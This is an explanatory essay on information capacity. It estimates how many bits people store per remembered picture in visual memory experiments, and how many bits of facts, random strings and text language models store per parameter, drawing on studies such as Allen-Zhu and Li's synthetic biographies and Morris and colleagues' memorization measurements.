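If people stored a 10-bit code for each picture, there would be only 1,024 possible codes. After 10,000 pictures, nearly every foil would match a stored code, and people would score about 50%. They scored 83%, so the formula gives a longer code. At any given score, doubling the number of pictures adds one bit, so much of the 13.8 bits reflects the size of the experiment.

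### The least storage that would do

Brady and colleagues call these bits "content-independent memory addresses", and point out that the model would give the same code length for colored letters as for natural scenes if people recognized both equally well. An address can also be longer than the information a memory has to hold.

To see how much longer, consider a memory that can only sort pictures into "seen" and "not seen". It accepts all 2,500 studied pictures, and it wrongly accepts 16% of new ones. Someone who could examine this memory without having seen the slides would know that every studied picture belongs to the accepted 16% of all possible pictures. Narrowing a picture down to 16% of the possibilities takes

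log₂(1/0.16) ≈ 2.6 bits

A memory of this kind therefore needs at least 2.6 bits a picture, or about 6,600 bits for the whole set. The random codes add up to 34,500. (A memory that could also grade how familiar each picture seemed could reach 92% correct with slightly less, about 2.2 bits.)

The extra 11 bits or so come from giving each of the 2,500 pictures its own number, which takes log₂ 2,500, or 11.3 bits per picture. But to recognize a picture, a person only needs to know that it was in the set, not which of the 2,500 it was.

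Much of this is unnecessary. A list of the codes in the order the pictures appeared also records that order, which the test doesn't require. There are 2,500 factorial possible orders, so recording the order takes about 24,600 bits. Sorting the codes numerically and writing down only the gaps between them would reduce the list to about 4 bits a picture, and a more efficient scheme could come closer to 2.6.

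The harder foils still require 4 bits, because each can be confused with only one stored object. A collision rate of 25% requires log₂ 4, or 2 bits, for each of the two kinds. If the details that identify an object are separate from those that identify its state, all three kinds of foil together require at least about 6.6 bits a picture, or 16,600 bits in total. Over the 5.5-hour session, that is 0.8 bits a second, a little over a third of the rate for the random codes.

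### Why the scores set no ceiling

The participants may have stored far more than this. Suppose someone kept a million bits about each of 84% of the pictures and nothing about the others. With new-category foils, this person would recognize the 84%, guess on the remaining 16% and score 92%, the same as a person with a 13.8-bit code for every picture. Standing's correction for guessing assumes that some pictures are remembered and the rest forgotten, whereas the random-code model assumes that every picture has a code.

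Another of Standing's experiments helps decide between them. Four people studied 100 pictures at a time and two days later had to pick out the one they had studied from 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pictures. If all the codes were equally short, each additional foil would add another chance of a collision. Students who had studied 100 pictures in the main experiment got 95% of pairs right, which implies a collision rate of 10% for each foil. With 31 foils, about three would match by chance, so the random-code model predicts a score of around 30%, but the four people got 92%.

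This fits the other account of memory much better. People seem to have forgotten about a tenth of the pictures and remembered the rest well enough to reject 31 foils as easily as one. The experiment was small, with 64 trials at each number of alternatives, but the gap between 30% and 92% is far too large to be chance. The foils were again random pictures, so we can't tell how much more detail people could have used against harder foils.

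The minimum storage implied by the results is also higher when the same people take a different test. In the repeat-detection task, Brady's participants mistook only 1.3% of new pictures for repeats. Narrowing a picture down to 1.3% of the possibilities takes 6.3 bits. Participants also missed 20% of the repeats that came after long gaps, which lowers the minimum to 4.3 bits per picture. The test that paired each studied picture with one from a new category gave a minimum of 2.6 bits.

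Brady and colleagues explain that adding more kinds of foil and crediting bits for each would count some information repeatedly. Someone who remembers an object's state, for example, probably also remembers something about which way it was facing, so tests of the two would overlap. A thousand overlapping tests could produce an enormous total this way. The researchers estimate that if half of the information overlapped between the two harder tests they used, the code would shrink from 17.8 to 16.8 bits.

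Recognition tests also don't measure memory for where and when people saw each picture. In *Spatial and temporal massive memory in humans*, Wolfe, Wick and colleagues (2023) showed people 300 objects in the squares of a 7-by-7 grid, then showed each object again and asked where it had been. Many participants could place 100 or more objects to within one square, after a correction for guessing. Narrowing a position from 49 squares to a 3-by-3 block gives log₂(49/9), or about 2.4 bits. For 100 objects, this adds up to roughly 240 bits, which a test of old against new pictures would miss. In another experiment, many people could tell when they had seen 60% to 80% of the repeated objects, to within a tenth of the session's length, compared with the 40% expected from guessing.

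### Comparing two pictures or judging one

A forced choice between an old picture and a new one may make memories look more detailed than they are. *Massive memory revisited* (Cunningham, Yassa and Egeth, 2015) compares this test to a multiple-choice exam. A student who has never learned the capital of Kazakhstan can still pick it by ruling out Paris, London and Buenos Aires. Similarly, someone with only a vague memory of the old picture may choose it because the other one looks new.

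Twenty-eight people studied 910 objects for 3 seconds each and then took two tests, each on different objects from that series. One was a forced choice with Brady's three kinds of foil. In the other, they saw one picture at a time and rated how sure they were that it was old or new. They called 60% of the old pictures old, and the researchers corrected the scores for a general tendency to answer "new".

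Cunningham and colleagues found that harder foils lowered performance more in the old/new test than in the forced choice. Compared with new-category foils, the two harder kinds lowered performance by 14% and 17% in the forced choice and by 32% and 38% in the old/new test. The researchers concluded that people's memories were often not detailed enough to judge a picture shown alone.

But this compares uncorrected scores with corrected ones. A forced-choice score can't fall much below 50% even if people remember nothing, while the corrected old/new score can fall to zero. Putting the forced-choice scores through the usual guessing correction removes the difference:

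| Foil | Forced choice, correct | Forced choice, corrected for guessing | Old/new, corrected | Highest old/new score expected from the same memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category | 88% | 76% | 53% | 59% |
| Same category | 75% | 50% | 35% | 37% |
| Changed state | 73% | 46% | 34% | 34% |

The corrected forced-choice scores fall by 34% and 39%, about as much as the old/new scores, so the experiment does not show that memory for details falls more when people judge one picture at a time.

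The old/new scores are still lower overall, but a single store of memories could produce both sets of scores. The expected scores in the last column come from signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements. In this model, every picture feels familiar to some degree, old pictures feel more familiar on average, and the feeling varies at random. In a forced choice, people compare the familiarity of two pictures and pick the more familiar one. With one picture, they can only compare its familiarity with a threshold, so they have less information. The expected scores are close to the observed ones, although the calculation assumes that the familiarity of the two pictures varies independently, which may not hold for very similar pictures. Cunningham and colleagues also used this model to calculate memory strength for new-category foils and got nearly the same value from both tests,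 1.66 and 1.64.

The answers do differ in how much information they convey. With new-category foils, a forced-choice answer that is right 88% of the time conveys about 0.47 bits about which picture is old. An old/new answer conveys about 0.24 bits if old and new pictures are equally common. Adding up answers without allowing for the type of test would therefore suggest that people had stored twice as much when they were given the forced-choice test as when they were given the old/new test.

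Other evidence suggests that people store details they can't always retrieve. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a 2012 study by Guerin and others in which people who had mistaken a similar picture for one they had seen overwhelmingly chose the right picture when it was offered under suitable conditions. These mistakes came from failing to use a stored detail. Cunningham and colleagues accept that this could also explain their own results. They also mention a patient with damage to the hippocampus who did badly on old/new tests but about as well as healthy people on forced choices, even when the wrong pictures were similar to the right ones.

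Memories may also affect people's answers without their knowing it. Masuoka, Nishiyama and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit effect of visual long-term memory for nonverbal objects on recognition judgment*, had people count the corners of meaningless objects without telling them that their memory would be tested. Seeing the objects still influenced their recognition judgements three weeks later. An ordinary recognition score could easily miss such memories.

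The gap is wider still when people have to describe pictures from memory. In one of Standing's experiments, people studied 200 pictures and then wrote a description of each one they could recall, typically in about six words. They recalled about 52. In a recognition test immediately afterwards, they recognized an estimated 175.

### Pictures without meaning

All these high scores come from pictures of recognizable things. *A review of visual memory capacity* (Brady, Konkle and Alvarez, 2011) concludes that people can remember thousands of objects in detail, but only if the objects are meaningful and connect with what they already know.

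In *Massive visual long-term memory is largely dependent on meaning*, Shoval, Gronau and Makovski (2022) tested this with scrambled pictures. They cut photographs of objects, many of them from Brady's collection, in half and turned one half upside down. The scrambled pictures had the same colors and much the same shapes but were harder to name. People saw hundreds of intact and scrambled objects for half a second each, then chose among four pictures: the old one, a new one and the mirror image of each. In the largest experiment, they told old from new for only about 65% of the scrambled objects, where guessing would give 50%, and did clearly better with intact ones.

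In another experiment, the researchers distorted every part of the objects until they were unrecognizable. People who had seen 240 of these pictures distinguished old ones from new ones 54.8% of the time. Corrected for guessing, this score means they remembered about 23 pictures.

The random-code formula assigns 6.7 bits to each distorted picture, or about 1,600 bits in all, even though people could barely recognize any of them. The collision rate is about 90%, so the least storage is log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits a picture, and around 35 bits for the whole set. This minimum describes such poor memory much better than the formula's estimate does.

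People were also poor at remembering which way an object had faced. Even for intact objects, they chose the right orientation over its mirror image less than 60% of the time in the first experiment and less than 55% in the larger one. At 55% accuracy, a choice between two orientations conveys less than 0.01 bits. Brady's participants remembered an object's state far better, perhaps because "open" and "closed" are themselves meaningful, as Shoval and colleagues suggest. They also saw each image for 3 seconds, compared with half a second here.

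Shoval and colleagues suggest that meaning might help by binding an object's visual features together in memory, or by helping people find the memory later. Meaning could also reduce the number of bits a picture requires. Someone who already knows what teapots look like only has to store how a particular teapot differs from others, but that knowledge doesn't help with a scrambled picture. If this is right, high scores for meaningful pictures partly reflect knowledge people had before the experiment, and each picture could add only a little new information.

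Even meaningful pictures are hard to remember if they resemble one another. Wolfe and colleagues also tested memory for 200 faces, which are meaningful to everyone. In the final test, people told old faces from new ones with 61% accuracy, compared with more than 80% for assorted objects. Accuracy for 200 doors was 55%.

Simpson, Wixted and Brady argue in *Memorability as An Emergent Property* that a picture is memorable largely because it differs from the others people see with it. They simulated recognition memory for 1,600 items that had random features and no built-in memorability. Some items were still consistently easier to remember, mainly those least like the rest. In experiments with people, they reversed which images were easy to remember by changing the other images in the set.

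This contradicts the random-code model's assumption that collisions do not depend on how pictures look. Brady and colleagues deliberately took most of their 2,500 objects from different categories, which kept confusions rare. A code length calculated from that set would not apply to 2,500 pictures of teapots, or to the scenes a person sees in an ordinary week, most of which resemble earlier ones.

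Distinctiveness may explain some of the benefit attributed to meaning. In *Contributions from Long-Term Memory Explain Superior Visual Working Memory Performance*, Park and Awh (2025) tested memory over much shorter periods. People remembered meaningful objects better than colors when each object appeared only once, but the advantage disappeared when the objects were repeated, as the colors were. The study did not test whether the same is true over hours or days. Novelty cannot explain Shoval's results, because the scrambled pictures in those experiments were also new each time.

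People also remember pictures less well when they are less engaged. In *During less engaging encoding conditions visual long-term memory is more limited*, Dayan, Kreichman and Gilaie-Dotan (2026) showed people Brady's object pictures under conditions that demanded much less engagement. After only 60 pictures, people scored 91% with dissimilar foils and 86% with similar ones, about the same as Brady's participants after 2,500. After 180 pictures, they had to pick the old picture out of six. They got 55% right with dissimilar foils and 41% with similar ones, compared with 17% for guessing. Most everyday looking is probably closer to these conditions than to Brady's, which is another reason to think Landauer's lifetime total for pictures is too high.

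## How many bits of fact can a language model store per parameter?

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) further trained existing language models to answer factual questions without looking anything up. Larger models answered more questions correctly, which suggested that their parameters held more facts, but the percentage of correct answers doesn't measure how many bits they stored.

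*Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2020) found that a model with 55 million parameters could store a million facts with 80% accuracy, and one with 160 million parameters could store 7 million. But facts vary in size, so these counts don't give a number of bits.

Test scores can also mislead about how much a model stores, because nobody knows how many bits the questions represent or how often the answers came up in training. Allen-Zhu and Li give the example of Llama 2, whose 70-billion-parameter version scored 63.6% on a benchmark of world knowledge, while the 7-billion version scored 48.9%. The larger model has ten times as many parameters and scored 1.3 times as high, but this doesn't show that it stores only 1.3 times as much knowledge.

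### Inventing the facts

Allen-Zhu and Li got around this by training models on biographies of people who don't exist. A program picks each person's name from 160 million possible names, then picks six other details at random from fixed lists:

| Detail | Equally likely alternatives | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
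| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| All six | about 212 trillion | 47.59 |

The number of possible combinations is the product of the number of options for each detail, so the logarithms add up, to about 47.6 bits per person. The biographies also give the city where the person works, but this is always the employer's headquarters, so it adds no bits for a model that has already stored each employer's location.

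Every choice is random and independent, so a model can't predict a fact from anything else it has learned. In real biographies, someone born in Lyon is more likely than most people to have studied in France, and a model could use that pattern to guess where a person studied without having memorized anything about them. The experimenters also know exactly how often each fact appears in training, which nobody knows for text from the web.

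At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters would store 200 million bits. At 47.6 bits per person, that is enough for the details of about 4.2 million people. But the model also has to learn which of the 160 million possible names are in use. For 3.8 million people, this takes log₂(160/3.8), or about 5.4 bits per name, by the same reasoning as for telling seen pictures from unseen ones. This brings the total to 53 bits per person, so the model can hold about 3.8 million people.

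### From predictions to stored bits

A model may have only partial knowledge of a fact, so Allen-Zhu and Li work from the probabilities it assigns. They run the trained model on the biographies and add up the code lengths of the tokens that state names and values. They ignore filler, such as the words "received mentorship and guidance from", because predicting it well shows no knowledge of the person. The stored information is then

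B = N(log₂ N₀ − L_name) + N(log₂ S₀ − L_value)

where N is the number of people, N₀ is the 160 million possible names and S₀ is the 212 trillion possible sets of details. L_name and L_value are the average code lengths, in bits, that the model gives to a person's name and to all six details.

If the model gives all six correct values a probability of 1, L_value is 0 and the model scores the full 47.6 bits. If it gives each correct value a probability of one half, L_value is 6 and it scores 41.6 bits. A model that has learned only the lists scores zero. The name term differs because even a perfect model can't predict whose biography comes next. At best, it gives each of the N names a probability of 1/N, which leaves a code length of log₂ N.

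B is a lower bound on the size of the store, which can be shown by counting. Suppose a tiny network has 3 bits of parameters, so training can leave it in one of 8 states, and it learns one fact with 1,024 equally likely values. Whatever the training method, the probability it gives to the right value can average at most 8/1,024 over all the possible facts, because the network can make only 8 different sets of predictions. In general, a network with k bits of parameters can average at most 2^k/T on a fact with T possible values. A network that gives the right value an average probability of p must therefore have at least log₂(pT) bits. This is the code length of the fact without the model, log₂ T, minus the code length with it. Allen-Zhu and Li extend the proof to many facts and to names.

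### Two bits per parameter

The main experiments used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with some later improvements. The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters and learned facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. Each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, almost always worded differently, because the program had 50 sentence patterns for each attribute and shuffled the order of the sentences.

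The best models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. When the facts amounted to 1.8 bits per parameter or less, the models learned nearly all of them. By that rule, a model with 100 million parameters could learn about 3.4 million people almost perfectly. Depth and width made little difference, although single-layer models did slightly worse. The best models still reached 2 bits per parameter when Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the biographies with random ID codes and varied the length of the codes, the alphabet and the number of codes per person.

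"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" excludes parameters for tokens that never appear in the biographies, so it counts 88 million parameters in the smallest standard GPT-2 instead of the usual 124 million. Counting all 124 million would reduce that model's capacity from 2 bits per parameter to about 1.4.

Training for longer doesn't seem to raise the figure much. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained much smaller models on up to 49,920 random facts, with as many as 40,000 exposures to each, and searched extensively for the best training settings. For each set of facts, they looked for the smallest model that could get every one right. For sets of 1,560 facts or more, that model stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.

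Basareh and colleagues nevertheless suggest that language models may have substantially more capacity than earlier studies found, but they leave out the embedding table, which contains a row of trainable numbers for every token. In their largest experiment, the layers of the network had only 4,617 parameters, which works out at 152 bits per parameter. Each entity was a token of its own, so the table made up 99% of all the parameters. Each entity had three 14-bit facts and a row of 19 numbers, which is about 2.2 bits per number in the table. Most of the facts could fit in the table, so it makes little sense to leave it out.

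Another of their experiments supports the 2-bit figure without a large table. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the smallest successful model had about 34,000 parameters, three-quarters of them outside the table. It stored 61,000 bits, or 1.8 per parameter. (Experiments with random strings instead of facts have given a higher figure, about 3.6.)

### Exposure, precision and junk

Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the measurement under less favourable conditions. The table shows approximate results for the best models, some calculated from the factor by which capacity fell.

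| Condition | Exposures | Bits of fact per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, 16-bit or 8-bit parameters | 1,000 | 2 |
| Standard model, 16-bit parameters | 100 | 1 |
| 4-bit parameters | 1,000 | 0.7 |
| Mixture of 32 experts | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| Mixture of 32 experts | 100 | 0.7 |
| Seven-eighths junk text | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| Seven-eighths junk text | 300 | 0.3 |
| Seven-eighths junk text | 100 | 0.05 |
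| Seven-eighths junk, useful text labelled | 300 | 1 |
| Seven-eighths junk, useful text labelled | 100 | 0.5 |

An exposure is one appearance of a fact in the training data. A single pass through a large collection of web pages could expose a model to the capital of France thousands of times, but it might include the founding date of a village school only once.

The network's design affects capacity mainly when exposures are few. Each layer normally has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Removing all the feed-forward parts made almost no difference after 1,000 exposures, so attention can store facts too. After 100 exposures, removing them reduced capacity by more than a third. The designs of Llama and Mistral, two newer model families, also matched GPT-2 after 1,000 exposures, but after 100, GPT-2 stored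 1.3 times as much as they did. Allen-Zhu and Li traced this gap to a more complicated feed-forward part, which is harder to train.

Rounding the parameters to 8 bits after training barely reduced capacity, so these models stored about a quarter of the theoretical maximum of 8 bits per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits removed more than half the capacity, although a method that rounds during training might do better. The 8-bit models stored the most for their file size, about 2 bits of fact per byte, compared with 1 bit at 16-bit precision and 1.4 bits at 4-bit precision.

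A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The models in this test used 8.8% of their parameters at a time, but standard models of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much. Estimates of how much a mixture-of-experts model can store should therefore use its total number of parameters.

The researchers drew the junk from biographies of 100 million other invented people, most of whom never appeared in a training run. The models couldn't learn these biographies, but training on them still interfered with learning the useful facts. After 100 exposures to the useful facts, capacity was a twentieth of what it was without junk. Capacity rose with more exposures, but even after 1,000 exposures with junk it was lower than after 100 without. Highly repetitive junk, about only 1,000 people, did not reduce capacity.

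Adding a special token at the start of every useful biography removed most of the damage. In practice, this might mean putting "wikipedia.org" in front of text from Wikipedia. Nobody has to tell the model which labels mark good sources. The label probably helps because useful and junk biographies look alike, and it lets the model treat them differently once it has learned that the labelled facts recur.

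### Facts a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li call knowledge extractable if a model can use it to answer questions, not only to complete a text it has seen. To test this, they gave each model further training on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?" Then they asked about the other half. The models had read those people's biographies but had never seen a question about them. Most models answered nearly as well as they completed biographies. Only models filled to capacity did noticeably worse, by a factor of about 1.2.

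Models trained on only one wording of each biography still stored almost 2 bits per parameter, even though they could answer almost no questions. One possible reason they couldn't answer is that a model can predict a fixed text from any of the words that come before. If Anya's employer always follows the same sentence about her degree, the model can learn to produce the employer after that sentence without connecting the employer to her name. It then can't answer a question that gives her name without that sentence.

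Fixed wording also gives the model more to memorize. If a text has six sentences in any order, each with 50 possible patterns, specifying the patterns and their order takes up to 43 bits, almost as many as the facts take. Allen-Zhu and Li don't count these bits, and they think that memorizing sentence structure explains the slightly lower capacity for facts. A model trained on fixed texts may therefore store considerably more information than its score includes, but the extra information is useful only for reciting those texts.

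When Llama 2 wrote 40 differently worded versions of every biography, the models' capacity for facts fell surprisingly little. Part of the drop came from irrelevant details that Llama 2 had added.

### Would Wikipedia and the textbooks fit?

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

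They took the size of Wikipedia, 4.5 billion words in early 2024, from the site's statistics. For textbooks, they searched the catalogues of three large publishers and found fewer than 2,100 titles from Pearson, 69,000 from Wiley and 24,000 from McGraw Hill. Because many textbooks overlap, they assumed that 100,000 books would cover the content of all those in English. At 400 pages a book and 400 words a page, that is 16 billion words, which brings the total to 20.5 billion.

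The next step is much weaker, because Allen-Zhu and Li only say they believe that these words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. That would require the texts to average less than 0.68 bits per word. The sample biography in their paper contains 47.6 bits in 54 words, or 0.88 bits per word. At that density, Wikipedia and the textbooks would contain 18 billion bits and need about 9 billion parameters. Ordinary prose could well contain less new information per word, because textbooks repeat one another and much of what they say follows from other facts. The estimate is not absurd, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

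But it applies only to facts. At 1 bit per character and five characters per word, storing the exact text would take about 100 billion bits, seven times the model's capacity.

The model would also need to see each fact enough times. Reading everything 1,000 times would mean training on 20.5 trillion words from these sources alone. Well-known facts appear in many places and would need fewer passes, but an obscure fact may appear in a single article. If the model saw each fact only 100 times, it would need 14 billion parameters to store the same 14 billion bits.

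### Real facts

*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (Lu, Li et al., 2024) used real facts, mostly from a table of 10 million rows about companies, with details such as founding date, registration number and longitude. It counted facts rather than bits, and defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could learn with at least 95% accuracy. Capacity grew linearly with the number of parameters. A line fitted to small models correctly predicted the capacity of a model eight times as large.

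As with the invented biographies, capacity levelled off after about 1,000 exposures. With fewer than 35 exposures, the models could hardly memorize facts accurately.

Lu and colleagues then used facts from Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion of them. They estimated that a model would need a trillion parameters, not counting embeddings, to learn them all in 100 passes, or about 67 parameters per fact. Even if each answer were one of 100 million equally likely alternatives, it would contain only 27 bits, so the model would store about 0.4 bits per parameter. This is less than half of what the biography experiments found after 100 exposures. The names that the model has to tell apart and the strict accuracy requirement may each account for some of the difference. The estimate also extends a straight-line trend to a model about 3,000 times larger than any the researchers trained.

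They concluded that storing all public facts in a language model was almost implausible. Model size is less of an obstacle now, since the largest models have trillions of parameters, as Basareh and colleagues note. But showing a model 15 billion facts 100 times each would still take 15 trillion words, at only ten words per fact.

Facts also share the parameters with everything else a model learns. When Lu and colleagues trained models to memorize facts and classify the sentiment of product reviews at the same time, the models memorized fewer facts. The order of training mattered even more. One model learned who wrote 76.1% of the books in a set, but after further training on company longitudes, it got none of them right. The 2-bit figure comes from experiments in which every fact kept appearing in the training data until the end.

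### Teaching a model fewer facts

*Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that when training data contains more facts than a model can hold, the model's accuracy falls below what its capacity would allow, especially if some facts are much more frequent than others.

Two models could store the same number of bits but differ in accuracy if one stores only part of each fact. Suppose the answer to each question is one of 300 universities, and a model has room for only half the bits in the full set of facts. If it stores half of the facts completely, it can answer at least half of the questions. If it instead stores half the bits of every fact, it narrows each answer to about 17 universities and gets only 6% right.

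Ye and colleagues therefore removed some of the training data. They used only the model's loss on each item to choose what to remove, with the aim of limiting the number of facts and evening out how often each appeared. With invented facts, this raised accuracy to the capacity limit. With Wikipedia text, it let a model with 110 million parameters memorize 1.3 times as many facts as it did from the full text. This matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full text.

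Without pruning, the larger model stored only about 1.3 times as many facts as the smaller one, despite having more than ten times the parameters. If both models had been full, the larger one should have stored roughly ten times as much. Something other than the number of parameters must have limited it, most likely too few exposures to most of the facts.

### Uneven frequency

The invented people all appear equally often, but in real text a few facts appear constantly and most appear rarely. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual recall to estimate the size of models, describes the effect as a cutoff, with a model memorizing the facts above a certain frequency and missing those below it. According to the paper, scores rise slowly because the frequencies follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in parameters adds about the same number of correct answers.

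*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) similarly reports that as models get smaller, they lose rarer topics first. Its topics range from climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas, and their coverage in training data varies by a factor of more than 10,000.

Training on some facts more often than others may not by itself reduce a model's capacity. Basareh and colleagues tested facts with power-law frequencies and found much the same relationship between model size and the number of facts. But even their rarest fact appeared at every training step, up to 40,000 times, while rare facts in ordinary training may appear only once or twice.

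A model can also fail to recall an answer that appeared in its training data. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested small open models on questions with such answers. Larger models answered more of them from memory, but showing a model a relevant passage from its training data still made the smallest model 2.4 times as accurate and the largest 1.9 times as accurate.

### Facts that imply one another

In the biography experiments, knowing one detail about a person doesn't help predict the others. But real facts overlap. For example, a model that has stored that one company is the parent of another should need no extra bits to store which is the subsidiary.

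Lu and colleagues found that models often fail to make this saving. Learning the same facts in both directions, from company to operator and from operator to company, took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated sets. Models also saved little or no capacity when learning the difference between two companies' longitudes, although they could have calculated it from the longitudes. They did save capacity when two details of a company were correlated, such as its type and the code for that type.

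More careful training may change this result. Basareh and colleagues tested symmetric relations, such as "sibling of", and facts that follow from two others. For example, if Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's parent, then Ann is Carla's grandmother. These related facts needed models as large as random facts did when the researchers tuned only two training settings, but smaller models were enough when they tuned more. Models can evidently use these relationships, but ordinary training may not get them to do so.

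In *Specification Oracles*, Cull and McCarthy (2026) found that a language model learned facts more accurately when the facts followed simple patterns. They generated small fictional worlds with 596 facts each and taught them to an existing model by training a small set of added parameters. In some worlds, most rooms in a region had the same hazard, material and owner, while in others every detail was random. Averaged over different numbers of added parameters, accuracy was 18.5 percentage points higher in worlds with some kind of pattern than in fully random ones. The benefit was smaller when the details depended on several rules at once.

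Patterns in the facts also affect the count of bits. Lu and colleagues found that models could sometimes give the right longitude for a company they had never seen, because its name mentioned a region. Such answers don't count as memorized facts, but they mean that a model limited to 2 bits per parameter could answer many more questions about facts that follow patterns than about random ones.

### Paraphrase

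The 50 sentence patterns in the biographies all state a fact directly, while ordinary texts often state it indirectly. One article gives a scientist's date of birth, another gives her age when she won a prize, and a third says she was born on the day a war ended. Whether these count as three exposures to one fact depends on whether the model connects them. The model's trouble with reversed facts suggests that it often won't. A fact that appears 1,000 times on the web may therefore get far fewer than 1,000 useful exposures, and the model may use up capacity by storing it in several forms.

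## How many bits can a model store of random strings and ordinary text?

The biography experiments measure only stored facts, but a model may also store the wording around them. Researchers measure everything a network stores by training it on random data, which it can learn only by memorizing. They did this with single artificial neurons long before language models existed.

### Two labels per weight

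A perceptron is a single artificial neuron. It multiplies each number in its input by an adjustable weight, adds up the products and outputs "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative. Suppose an experimenter gives it random input patterns and tosses a coin to decide the correct answer for each. Each correct answer then contains 1 bit of information.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of the 2^N possible ways of labelling N patterns a perceptron with d weights can learn. Unless the patterns happen to line up in some special way, the number is

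C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

A perceptron with two weights can learn 6 of the 8 labellings of three patterns, 8 of the 16 labellings of four patterns, and 20 of the 1,024 labellings of ten. A perceptron with any number of weights can learn exactly half of the labellings when there are twice as many patterns as weights.

A large perceptron has a sharp limit on how many random labels it can learn. An approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* implies that a perceptron with 1,000 weights can learn random labels for 1,800 patterns in all but about one case in a million, but for 2,200 patterns in only about one case in 100,000.

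The limit appears because each labelled pattern rules out the weight settings that would give the wrong answer. At first, some of the remaining settings would answer "yes" to the next pattern and others "no", so the perceptron can learn either label. As patterns accumulate, the remaining settings become so alike that they usually all give the same answer to a new pattern, and a label chosen by coin toss differs from that answer half the time. Cover showed that the number of patterns a perceptron can learn before one doesn't fit behaves like the number of coin tosses needed to get d tails, which averages 2d.

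This argument allows the weights unlimited precision, so rounding does not cause the limit. In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner also arrived at two patterns per weight, using statistical physics to calculate how the range of weights that fit all the patterns shrinks as patterns are added. Good learning algorithms can reach this limit, according to *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989). Hebb's rule, a cruder method that strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together, stores only about 0.14 random patterns per neuron in a fully connected network, compared with 2 per neuron for the best weights.

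Networks with more than one layer are harder to analyse. *Capacity of Two-Layer Feedforward Neural Networks with Binary Weights* cites proofs that the capacity of a two-layer network grows at least as fast as the number of weights, and at most a logarithmic factor faster. Bits per parameter is therefore a reasonable unit for larger networks too, although the theory does not tell us how many bits per parameter a language model can store.

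### Memorization beyond a reference model

A model may give an ordinary sentence a short code simply because it has learned English. Morris and colleagues call the information about the particular sentence unintended memorization, and the knowledge of English generalization. If X is the training data, Θ the true process that produces such data and M the trained model, then

unintended memorization = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, M)

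This is the mutual information between the data and the model, given full knowledge of how such data arise. It therefore counts only what the model adds about these particular examples.

Nobody knows the true process behind English text, so a reference model takes its place. For a single text x, the estimate is

U(x) = max(0, L_ref(x) − L_model(x))

where L_ref and L_model are the code lengths under the reference model and the trained model. If the reference model needs 250 bits for a passage and the trained model needs 180, the trained model has memorized 70 bits of it. If the trained model needs 260, the count is zero.

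A weak reference model would cause some of the trained model's general competence to be counted as memorization, and one that had seen the same passages would hide real memorization.

### Strings with nothing to generalize

Random strings avoid this problem because the process that generates them is known. Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 symbols. Each token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits to encode, so a sequence takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. No model can encode sequences it hasn't seen in fewer than 704 bits on average, and learning one sequence doesn't help with another. If a model needs fewer bits for a training sequence, the reduction must therefore come from memorization.

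The researchers trained each model on datasets of increasing size. The models memorized almost all of the small datasets, but as the datasets grew, the total number of memorized bits levelled off. At 3.5 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters can store about 3.5 million bits, or about 5,000 sequences of 704 bits each. If trained on 50,000 sequences, it would still store about 3.5 million bits, an average of only 70 bits per sequence.

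With 16-bit parameters, capacity ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter across models of different widths and depths, with a mean of 3.51. With 32-bit parameters, the range was 3.02 to 4.23 and the mean was 3.83. Doubling the bits in each parameter raised mean capacity by only 9%, so most of the extra bits did not hold retrievable information. The paper's headline figure is about 3.6 bits per parameter.

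### What happens with ordinary text

Morris and colleagues then trained models on deduplicated 64-token excerpts from web pages, using a larger model trained on the full collection as the reference. Unintended memorization again rose with dataset size, but this time it peaked and then fell instead of levelling off.

The researchers attribute the fall to generalization. A model that can't store every excerpt separately does better to use its parameters for patterns that many excerpts share. This explanation is plausible, but the way they measure memorization probably exaggerates the fall. Suppose a small model would need 290 bits to encode an excerpt it had never seen, and needs 260 after training on it. The model has learned something about the excerpt, but its score is zero if the larger reference model needs only 250 bits. As the dataset grows, this happens to more excerpts, so a lower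 total does not show that the model has lost all the details.

The loss on new text followed a pattern called double descent. More training data normally improves predictions on new text, but here they got worse as the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved once the dataset exceeded it. Near the peak in loss, a model can only just fit its training data, and doing so interferes with learning useful patterns. With more data, it can no longer store each excerpt separately, and information shared between excerpts becomes more useful.

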